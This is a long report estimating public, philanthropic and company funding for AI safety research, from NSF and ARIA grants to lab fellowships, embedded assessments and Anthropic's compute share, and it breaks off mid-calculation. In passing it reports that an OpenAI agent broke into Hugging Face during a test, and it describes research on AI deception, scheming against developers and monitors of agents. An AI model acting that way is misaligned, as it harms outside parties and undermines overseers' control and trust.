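NSF announced the first 11 projects, totaling $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Princeton received money for software that monitors robots and intervenes when they are about to do something dangerous. Virginia Tech and Berkeley are working on power grids, and the University of Virginia is working on rare situations that make self-driving cars fail. Judging by their summaries, only two of the 11 projects are plainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

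It is hard to say how much of this is AI safety in the narrow sense. NSF mentioned systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended in its call, which is close to the field's central worry, and Open Philanthropy filed its share under risks from advanced AI. But if only the two generative AI projects count, the first round contributed about $2 million, assuming awards of average size, rather than $10.9 million. The right figure is probably between the two, since methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may carry over from robots to language models.

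NSF has archived the call, which covered only the two fiscal years. The projects last three or four years, so researchers are still spending the money. With both rounds running, the public part is roughly $4 million a year.

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced GARD, a programme to protect machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them. One compilation lists GARD's budget as $10 million for fiscal year 2024 alone, as much as Congress allowed the US safety institute that year. Most of this work is AI safety only in the broad sense, and both contractors and universities carry it out.

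DARPA's newer programme, AI Forge, is closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) drew up the research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, a nonprofit will run a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that will choose and manage the projects. Universities will lead the research.

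In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), Matthew Marge, the programme's manager at DARPA, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for awards to projects of up to a year. An NSF project at the $800,000 limit gets about $267,000 a year, so a one-year AI Forge project at the bottom of Marge's range would have nearly three times as much. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports almost 130 responses from universities to its first request for information.

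Funding seems to have been slower to arrive. In August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* says the first application cycle has closed and the next schedule is not yet available. DARPA's announcements give the size of awards but no overall budget, so for now AI Forge adds nothing to a count of money paid out.

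### British public money and its partners

Britain's largest research programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious and risky research. It originally aimed to build AI systems whose actions come with a mathematical proof of safety. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, another would build an AI able to use them, and others would test the result in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials.

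ARIA set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit to build the AI. ARIA paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months, and planned for the winner to work from the start of 2026 until the programme ended in December 2027 (ARIA, 2025). Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award.

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Several successive frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so ARIA thought the labs would soon produce many of the needed abilities without its help. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win. ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of the trial applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's new focus, as of May 2026, on better tools and cybersecurity.

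ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million, so the £18 million (31%) appears to have moved to other work. Spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2027, the total is about £15 million ($20 million) a year, though payments may be lower for a while. According to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA accepts cybersecurity proposals all year round but expects to fund only a few and may make no awards in a given quarter.

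ARIA's change of direction affects how much of its funding counts as AI safety. It now wants teams to use AI to write software with machine-checked proofs that it is secure. The rule that excludes the Treasury's cyber defence money from AI safety would also exclude most of ARIA's new awards. Dalrymple would presumably disagree, having argued that hardening critical systems is part of protecting the public from AI, and that the same tools will help people oversee AI systems as they carry out research. It seems reasonable to count the tools and leave out the security products, although ARIA doesn't publish separate figures for them.

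Some of ARIA's money goes outside universities. One of its trial projects went to a start-up, HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains.

The Alignment Project fits the narrow sense of AI safety much more clearly, but its funders are harder to separate. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and raised the total to £27 million in February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of £450,000. Fewer than 8% of applications succeeded, compared with about 12% in FLI's 2015 round.

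One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for an AI system that judges how reliable its information is and has little tendency to act on its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain an AI system. Two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, received money to make model training more predictable.

The Alignment Project's co-funders include four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), several charities and investment funds, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives an amount only for OpenAI, £5.6 million. That is 21% of the total, so governments paid for at most 79%, or £21.4 million, and probably a good deal less. Some of the public money may also be included in the budgets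 of ARIA and the British, Canadian and Australian safety institutes, which are all partners, so adding the full Alignment Project total to those budgets could count some money twice.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allows recipients to get part of their award as computing credits instead of cash. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its progress, so a £1 million grant announced in February 2026 is paid out gradually as the work proceeds. Hardly any of the £27 million can have reached researchers before 2026.

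In February the UK AI Security Institute and the government both promised a second round for that summer, but by August the website for *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The institute's earlier schemes were smaller. Its *Grants* page lists the Challenge Fund, which is open to universities and nonprofits but not to companies, and 20 projects on the wider social risks of AI.

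### Private money in university laboratories

Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in 2025 for research on how to test AI systems. Universities do much of the work it supports, but the money counts as philanthropy.

Schmidt Sciences opened two further calls in 2026. The interpretability call offers $300,000 to $1 million per project. The Science of Trustworthy AI call offers up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, over one to three years, with decisions due in the summer. A $5 million award would equal half the funding of the whole 2025 programme. The first aim in *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* is to understand why current training still produces models whose goals go wrong in new conditions.

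| Programme | Announced | Payer | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million for 2023 and 2024 | NSF $15 million, Open Philanthropy $5 million | closed to new proposals |
| GARD | $10 million for fiscal year 2024 | DARPA | mostly broad-sense robustness work |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | DARPA and NSF | no active projects in August |
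| Safeguarded AI | £59 million to the end of 2027 | ARIA | turned towards cybersecurity |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | governments, companies, charities and investors | 60 projects, second round unlikely this year |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | philanthropy | two new calls |

NSF's and ARIA's programmes together provide about $24 million of public money a year. The government share of the Alignment Project could add as much as $29 million in total, spread over the length of its projects. Public research grants are therefore well below the roughly $119 million a year that governments have budgeted for safety institutes. Most of the money for both the grants and the institutes is British.

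### What universities pay themselves

A 2023 estimate put the academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of $1 million, after excluding everything that effective altruist funders had paid for. The low end counts only academics with ties to effective altruism, and the high end includes people working on loosely related problems. The best guess is low because Open Philanthropy and similar donors already supported most of the well-known university groups.

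Even so, $1 million looks too small. At the time more than 200 researchers listed "AI safety" as a label on their Google Scholar profiles, though many of them worked for companies or nonprofits. If 60 were professors who earned $200,000 a year and spent half their time on safety, their universities would have paid $6 million a year for that time in salaries alone. All three of those inputs are invented, and a better estimate would require checking which professors paid part of their salaries from grants.

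Funding for doctoral students is even harder to count, because it often comes from general public money. In 2022 the British research funder UKRI announced £117 million for at least 500 doctoral students in AI, or up to £58,500 per student per year over four years. If 25 of them chose safety topics, the government would be spending almost £1.5 million a year on safety research that wouldn't appear on any list of safety grants.

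### The argument that academia matches everyone else

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, puts academia's contribution much higher. It uses a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities, to argue that ordinary academics contribute about as much to AI safety as the people who work on it deliberately. It calls the deliberate work "EA safety", after effective altruism, and includes in it the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as well as MIRI, FHI and independent researchers. The essay thus compares two groups of researchers rather than two sources of funding, and companies already funded part of the smaller group.

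The essay starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the share of their work that matters for controlling very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes to capabilities, and S is the share that goes to making present systems safe. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps with present safety. SL is the part of present safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

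As an example with invented values, assume there are 90,000 academics, C is 50%, S is 5%, CS is 4% and SL is 10%. Capabilities work then contributes 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.2%, and present safety work contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The total is 0.7% of the field, or 630 people.

The essay then applies a discount of 80%, on the grounds that people who are trying to solve some other problem will be less useful than people who aim at this one. That leaves 126. A review of the safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these numbers the two groups are about equal. Other discounts give very different answers:

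| Discount | Academic equivalent | Compared with 110 dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 630 | 5.7 times |
| 50% | 315 | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 126 | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 63 | 0.6 times |
| 95% | 32 | 0.3 times |
| 98% | 13 | 0.1 times |

Going from 80% to 90% halves the result, because the formula uses the remaining fraction, which falls from 20% to 10%. The result is equally sensitive to SL, which appears in both halves of the formula. Someone who thinks we can learn almost nothing about far more capable systems from work on today's should set SL near zero, in which case the size of academia no longer matters.

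Most of the researchers who replied to the essay wanted a heavier discount. One thought that the dedicated group did about 70% of the work by value, which leaves academia 30%, or 0.43 times as much. With the invented values above, that implies a discount of about 92%. The same person thought that alignment needs focused attention and that research with other aims would seldom help with its core problems. Another guessed that not having the risk in mind might reduce a researcher's usefulness by as little as 10% or as much as 98%.

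The essay's examples fit its argument poorly. It lists nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out someone's goals from their behaviour. It also credits the dedicated group with about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019 alone, and rates two of them above anything on the academic list. The author replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, and later judged the numbers wrong but the argument sound.

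That seems about right. The model leaves out academics outside computer science and counts the best-known university safety centres as non-academic, in a group where perhaps a third of the work took place on campuses. Both choices lower the academic figure. The two sides could be equal, but that conclusion depends on a discount that nobody has measured.

The discounted headcount also can't be converted into spending, because the discount reflects how useful the work is. A university that spends $100,000 on research that is one-fifth as useful has still spent $100,000. A table of payers has to include the full amount if the project meets the narrow definition of AI safety, and leave it out otherwise.

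### Counting papers

A second measure, the number of papers, doesn't depend on guessing a discount. One count comes from searching arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work, for phrases specific to AI safety and counting each matching paper once.

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 |
| 2022 | 427 |
| 2023 | 890 |
| 2024 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 3,813 |

The total rose almost elevenfold in four years. Some of that is real growth, but a search by phrase also picks up changes in what people call their work. A professor who wrote about "robustness" in 2019 may describe the same line of research as "AI safety" in 2025, when the term attracts readers and grants. A search for "agent foundations" also misses much of the early work, because people studied idealised models of rational agents for years before that label became common.

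The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. A separate search found 25 papers on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of them as safety work would include a lot of ordinary product research.

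Paper counts can show where a list of funders is incomplete. A search for work on the internal mechanisms of models finds about 1,190 papers from 2021 to 2025, but the same compilation includes only about $1 million in traceable grants specifically for interpretability. That is less than $900 a paper, or less than a month's pay for a doctoral student at most American universities. Some of the missing money is in general grants to safety groups, and the rest must have come from companies, ordinary research grants and the universities themselves.

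## 2023 to 2026: company grants and fellowships for outside researchers

Frontier labs support some of those papers by giving outside researchers grants, stipends and free use of their models. The cash sums are small and fairly easy to trace. The non-cash support is harder to value because some of it, such as a look inside an unreleased model, is not for sale.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which AI developers work together on safety. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the donors as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

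The page doesn't give each funder's contribution, and the eight probably didn't pay equal amounts. Only four of them are companies, so counting the whole fund as company spending overstates what the labs paid. It may also double count money already included in Tallinn's or Schmidt Sciences' totals.

The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. It chose the first grantees by invitation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. By November 2024 it had awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety tests, ways of assessing dangerous capabilities, and methods for detecting deception by AI systems.

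The second round was an open competition. More than 100 teams applied and 11 won, sharing over $5.2 million. The average grant was about $473,000, up from about $333,000 in the first round. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated 11 December 2025, lists the winners. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, received money for monitors that watch AI agents from the outside. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A Caltech project uses AI to detect biological threats. The rule that excluded the British Treasury's biosecurity money would exclude this project too, so not quite all of the $5.2 million is for AI safety in the narrow sense.

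The fund's grants have produced at least two tests. SecureBio wrote 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, to test whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts about bacterial threats. Both groups also won money in the second round.

The Frontier Model Forum usually puts the fund's size at more than $10 million. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, and in it the executive director writes that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million. But the two grant rounds add up to about $9.2 million. Running costs or smaller grants may explain the difference. For a yearly count, the best figures are zero in 2023, $4 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in 2025. Using the announced amount instead would put more than $10 million in 2023, when the fund hadn't made any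 grants.

Companies also support the Forum itself, which had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. It spent more than half its budget on programmes, such as guidance on how to test models for biological risks.

### Fellowships

A fellowship pays a researcher directly for a few months, usually with help from the company's staff. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. Fellows receive $3,850 a week from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Batycka in *AI News*. The total over 21 weeks is $80,850, a yearly rate of about $200,000. That total is more than the $75,000 stipend that students on the earlier Superalignment fellowship could get for a whole year. Anthropic also runs a fellows programme.

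A fellowship costs a company more than the stipends. If a company took 20 fellows on OpenAI's terms and gave each of them $10,000 of compute a month for five months (the number of fellows and the amount of compute are invented), it would pay about $1.6 million in stipends and $1 million for compute. Its staff would also spend time supervising the fellows, but that cost would appear in the company's payroll rather than in the fellowship's budget.

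Fellowships also work as recruitment. If the company hired eight of the 20 fellows afterwards, their pay would move from outside grants to lab-internal spending. The company's safety budget would rise, and universities and nonprofits would have eight fewer people to hire. A tally of grants alone would count the whole fellowship as support for independent research, although for those eight it was closer to recruitment.

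Batycka noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship within hours of a New Yorker investigation that reported the company had dissolved its internal safety teams. There is little sign that OpenAI is directly replacing employees with fellows. It moved the 25 or so researchers left on its Superalignment team to other teams, and it still has staff who test and monitor its models. If it did replace employees with fellows, outside funding could go up while total spending went down. At $300,000 a person, employing those 25 researchers for a year would have cost $7.5 million, as much as the stipends of 93 fellows.

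### Free models and credits

A lab can also give outsiders credits for its API, the service through which other people's software uses its models. The auditing nonprofit AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

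It is easy to put very different values on the same credits. Suppose a lab gives an auditor credits with a list price of $100,000, and the auditor uses 60% of them before they expire. The lab's cost of running the models is 40% of the list price. Without the gift, the auditor would have bought only $15,000 of use. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Way of valuing the credits | Value |
|---|---|
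| List price of the credits given | $100,000 |
| List price of the credits used | $60,000 |
| Lab's cost of supplying them | $24,000 |
| What the auditor would have bought anyway | $15,000 |

The right entry in a table of payers is $24,000, the gift's cost to the lab. Even this could be too high, because if the lab ran the models on otherwise idle chips, the extra cost would be little more than electricity.

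Early access to models is even harder to value because it has no price, though a tester may value a few weeks with an unreleased model more than a large grant. OpenAI has let outside groups test unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they looked at subjects such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. OpenAI also gives testers funding or subsidised compute that doesn't depend on their results, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures.

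### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test, one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for such evaluations. The principles give a lab time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

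On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding how models behave. The other two are Apollo Research and the interpretability start-up Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
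| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
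| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

OpenAI will pay for compute and provide devices and a temporary workspace for its pilot with Transluce, but neither Transluce nor its staff will take any payment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's own funders therefore cover its salaries, so philanthropy and OpenAI share the cost. Unlike in the usual company grant, donors are helping to pay for checks on a company's work.

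The labour is probably worth more than the desks and laptops. Six Apollo people working for four months adds up to two years of full-time work, or $600,000 at the $300,000 a year that Farquhar assumed for company researchers in 2016. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to supply Apollo with the compute and tools for its tests. If OpenAI pays nothing beyond that, the $600,000 should be counted as spending by whoever funds Apollo.

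Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Any fee would still count as company spending on safety, but it would be a purchase, and so weak evidence of how much OpenAI supports independent research.

OpenAI's rules for all four include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict how soon people can move between an auditor and the company it audits. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This screening protects secrets, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who examines it. The possible conflicts are substantial. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that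 Goodfire turned it down.

The publication terms are more detailed:

- Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
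- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the nonprofit's safety and security committee, will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Under Transluce's terms, the public would learn nothing directly about that stage, even if the board's committee did.

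### Does company money compromise outsiders?

An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Even without bribes or threats, its staff may go easy on a company because they know where next year's money will come from.

Some groups respond by refusing company money. Varun Godbole asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid AVERI for an audit, and AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, replied that the group had taken no compensation for it. Transluce has also chosen not to take payment for its pilot. Refusing payment removes the simplest conflict of interest, but someone else then has to fund the work, and few donors could pay for audits of every large AI company.

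Brundage also raised the idea of pooled industry funding, in which many companies pay into a shared fund and no single company decides which auditor gets the money. The AI Safety Fund is a small example. A grantee who embarrasses one of its four companies doesn't necessarily lose the support of the other three. Pooling protects grantees less when all the companies share an interest, such as avoiding a finding that would lead to strict regulation. The AI Safety Fund is also less separate from the companies than it was. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, whose board consists of company executives, now manages the grants itself.

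A company's control over access seems to threaten an assessor's independence more than its money does. Transluce can ask to see more while it works, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Even an assessor that takes no money from the company needs its permission to do the work, and to do it again the next year. Transluce responds by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to describe the limits on its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

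Critics think the limits are too tight. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

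Apollo's behaviour is some evidence that researchers can take company money and still criticise the companies. It won a grant from the companies' fund in 2025, but in February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a case it includes in its *Scheming research*. On 4 December, with Apollo's pilot at OpenAI under way, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's view that its access was too limited for a credible assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

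This is only one group, and a well-known one that could probably find other funders. If an assessor softened a finding to keep a contract, the public wouldn't see it, so the visible cases are bound to make outside assessors look braver than they are on average.

### Cyberdefence and research on children

Two of OpenAI's 2026 announcements are hard to place, and one of them is large enough to swamp every other figure for company grants.

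On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations that run essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. It covers subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Support will go first to water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits in the United States, and later to partner countries.

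This programme counts as AI safety only in the broad sense, under security. One could argue for the narrow sense, because OpenAI expects AI to make cyberattacks far more common and an attack on a power grid could do severe harm. But the money does nothing to make a model less willing or less able to attack, so the rule that excluded the Treasury's cyberdefence programmes excludes this one too.

OpenAI will spend less than the $1 billion it committed. If $900 million of that were software at list price, and supplying the software cost OpenAI 40% of that price (both numbers are invented), the commitment would cost $460 million, less whatever customers pay. The organisations may also take years to use the full amount, or never use some of it. Counting the full $1 billion as safety grants in 2026 would add more than 100 times what the AI Safety Fund paid out in its two rounds.

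In the second announcement, on 12 November, OpenAI committed $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. The money will help researchers develop ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for young people. Research teams will control their own conclusions, and the network will publish negative and inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI did not say how it would divide the money or when the research would take place.

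This funding is much closer in form to a safety grant than the cyberdefence programme is, because it pays outside researchers to study how AI affects people. It counts as AI safety only in the broad sense that includes content moderation, because the research concerns products already in ordinary use, although a chatbot can seriously harm a child. The independence rules are good, but they don't change this classification.

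| OpenAI programme | Form | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Fellowship | Stipends | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded assessments | Compute, workspace and access | Yes, at OpenAI's cost | Yes, at OpenAI's cost |
| Cyberdefence, $1 billion | Mostly subsidised products | No | Yes, at OpenAI's cost |
| Research on children, $2 million | Research funding | No | Yes |

Payments for finding security flaws are also a borderline case. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for a single exceptional report, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A flaw that exposes customers' billing details is a matter of ordinary security, but one that let a thief copy OpenAI's most capable model would fall within the narrow sense, because the thief could then run the model without its safeguards. The $172,000 is the maximum for one report, so it doesn't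 show what the programme costs in a year.

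## 2016 to 2026: estimating what AI companies spend on their own safety work

Frontier labs rarely give a dollar figure for their own safety work, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying either the number of safety staff by a cost per person or the company's compute spending by the share that goes to safety. The two methods measure different things, and for a large lab in 2026 their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

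### Staff multiplied by cost

Farquhar used the staff method for 2016, with a loose guess of $300,000 per researcher. A fuller version came out in 2023 as part of an overview of AI safety funding. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a start-up founded in 2022, and it estimates what their safety teams would cost if they worked at nonprofits such as MIRI or Redwood Research. The formula is short:

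cost per year = safety staff × average salary × 2

Salaries are doubled to cover everything else an employer pays for. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30%, and office space, travel, events and compute come on top of that. The estimate uses two as a rule of thumb, with tax returns as a rough check. They showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood.

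For example, a company with 50 safety researchers (an invented number) on an average salary of $300,000 would spend 50 × $300,000 × 2, or $30 million a year. The published estimate for all four companies together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. With the same doubling, $32 million would pay for about 53 people at an average salary of $300,000, or 80 at $200,000.

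Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of multiplier. Using MIRI's ratio instead of doubling lowers the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's raises it to about $53 million, close to the top of the published range.

The author thought $32 million was plausible because companies had made important contributions to the field, such as Anthropic's work on interpretability. Those contributions are weak evidence of how much the companies spent, since a small team can make important contributions too.

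### What the staff method leaves out

The multiplier came from nonprofits, so it allows only for a nonprofit's use of compute. MIRI worked mostly on mathematics and needed few chips. The author acknowledged that the estimate was probably low, because a company like OpenAI would spend much more on compute than Redwood could.

The gap was already large in 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year, according to Epoch AI. If 60% of that went to R&D and 6% of the R&D portion went to safety (shares taken from later years), Anthropic's safety compute alone would have cost about $16 million, half the estimate for all four companies. Applying the same shares to the roughly $1.7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2023 gives another $61 million. The real shares for 2023 are unknown, but adding even half of these amounts to the $32 million estimate would take the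 total past the top of the range. The range reflects uncertainty about staff numbers and pay, and does not account for the missing compute costs.

The staff method also gets worse as AI does more of the research. Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's own index. Claude models did the rating, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. An AI agent that runs safety experiments draws no salary and costs only compute. If a lab replaced ten junior researchers with agents, the staff method would show a cut in safety spending even if the lab spent more.

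### Anthropic's 6%

The second method requires the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety. Anthropic published such a share on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how much of their R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chip and electricity use leaves records, so it is harder to exaggerate than a commitment to safety.

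Anthropic classified about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July 2026 as safety research. It left out any work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its misuse filters, so it considers the figure conservative, 凤凰网 reports.

The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of total effort. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of it went to safety, that research staff cost another $1 billion, and that 15% of them worked on safety. Safety would have cost $246 million in compute and $150 million in staff, or 7.8% of the combined $5.1 billion. The more a lab's safety researchers rely on thinking and small experiments, the further safety's share of compute falls below its share of the budget.

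Reports differ on what a second number in the disclosure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes gives it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. The Chinese report gives it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research, which would mean that Anthropic's agents use twice the share of compute for safety that the company does overall. Both reports give the same 6% figure, and the dollar estimate below doesn't use the 12%.

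One week of data may not reflect safety's usual share of compute, because a single training run can take up a large part of the available chips. For example, if R&D uses 100 units of compute in a normal week, with 6 for safety and 40 for one big training run, safety's share is 6%. When the run finishes, if its chips sit idle the next week, the share rises to 6 out of 60, or 10%, even though safety work hasn't changed. A week early in a very large run would make the share look unusually low. Anthropic has said it hopes to publish more of these measurements, and several weeks spread over a year would be far more useful than one.

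Safety's share could also rise because a company did less of everything else. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down. Dean and Larsen compare a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities with one that has cut this to 20% under a slowdown. If safety research took 4% of all compute in both cases, its share of R&D compute would rise from 6% to 17% with no extra spending. Anyone comparing shares before and after a slowdown would also need the dollar amounts.

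### From a share to dollars

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion. The 6% applies only to the R&D part of that spending, and the split between R&D and other uses in 2026 has to be inferred.

The best available split between R&D and serving customers is for 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models that year, earned $4.5 billion in revenue and kept 40% of that revenue after the cost of serving customers. The other 60%, or $2.7 billion, is the estimated cost of compute for customers. R&D was therefore about 60% of the combined $6.8 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

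The same data cover MiniMax and Z.ai, whose figures come from the documents they published when they went public:

| | Revenue | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

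The sample is only three companies, but it fits the expected pattern, in which a lab with few customers uses nearly all its chips for research and the research share falls as sales grow. Anthropic's sales have grown a great deal since 2025, which suggests an R&D share below 60% in 2026.

Anthropic's sales of its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft are another reason its R&D share may be below 60%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not. Anthropic's compute bill thus includes chips that serve other companies' cloud customers, and it may be unable to move those chips to research. However, the real R&D share in 2025 could have been above 60%, because Epoch AI treated the reported cost of training as all of R&D compute, and that cost may have left out smaller experiments.

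Half seems a reasonable middle value. Applying the 6% to a yearly rate of $40 billion gives:

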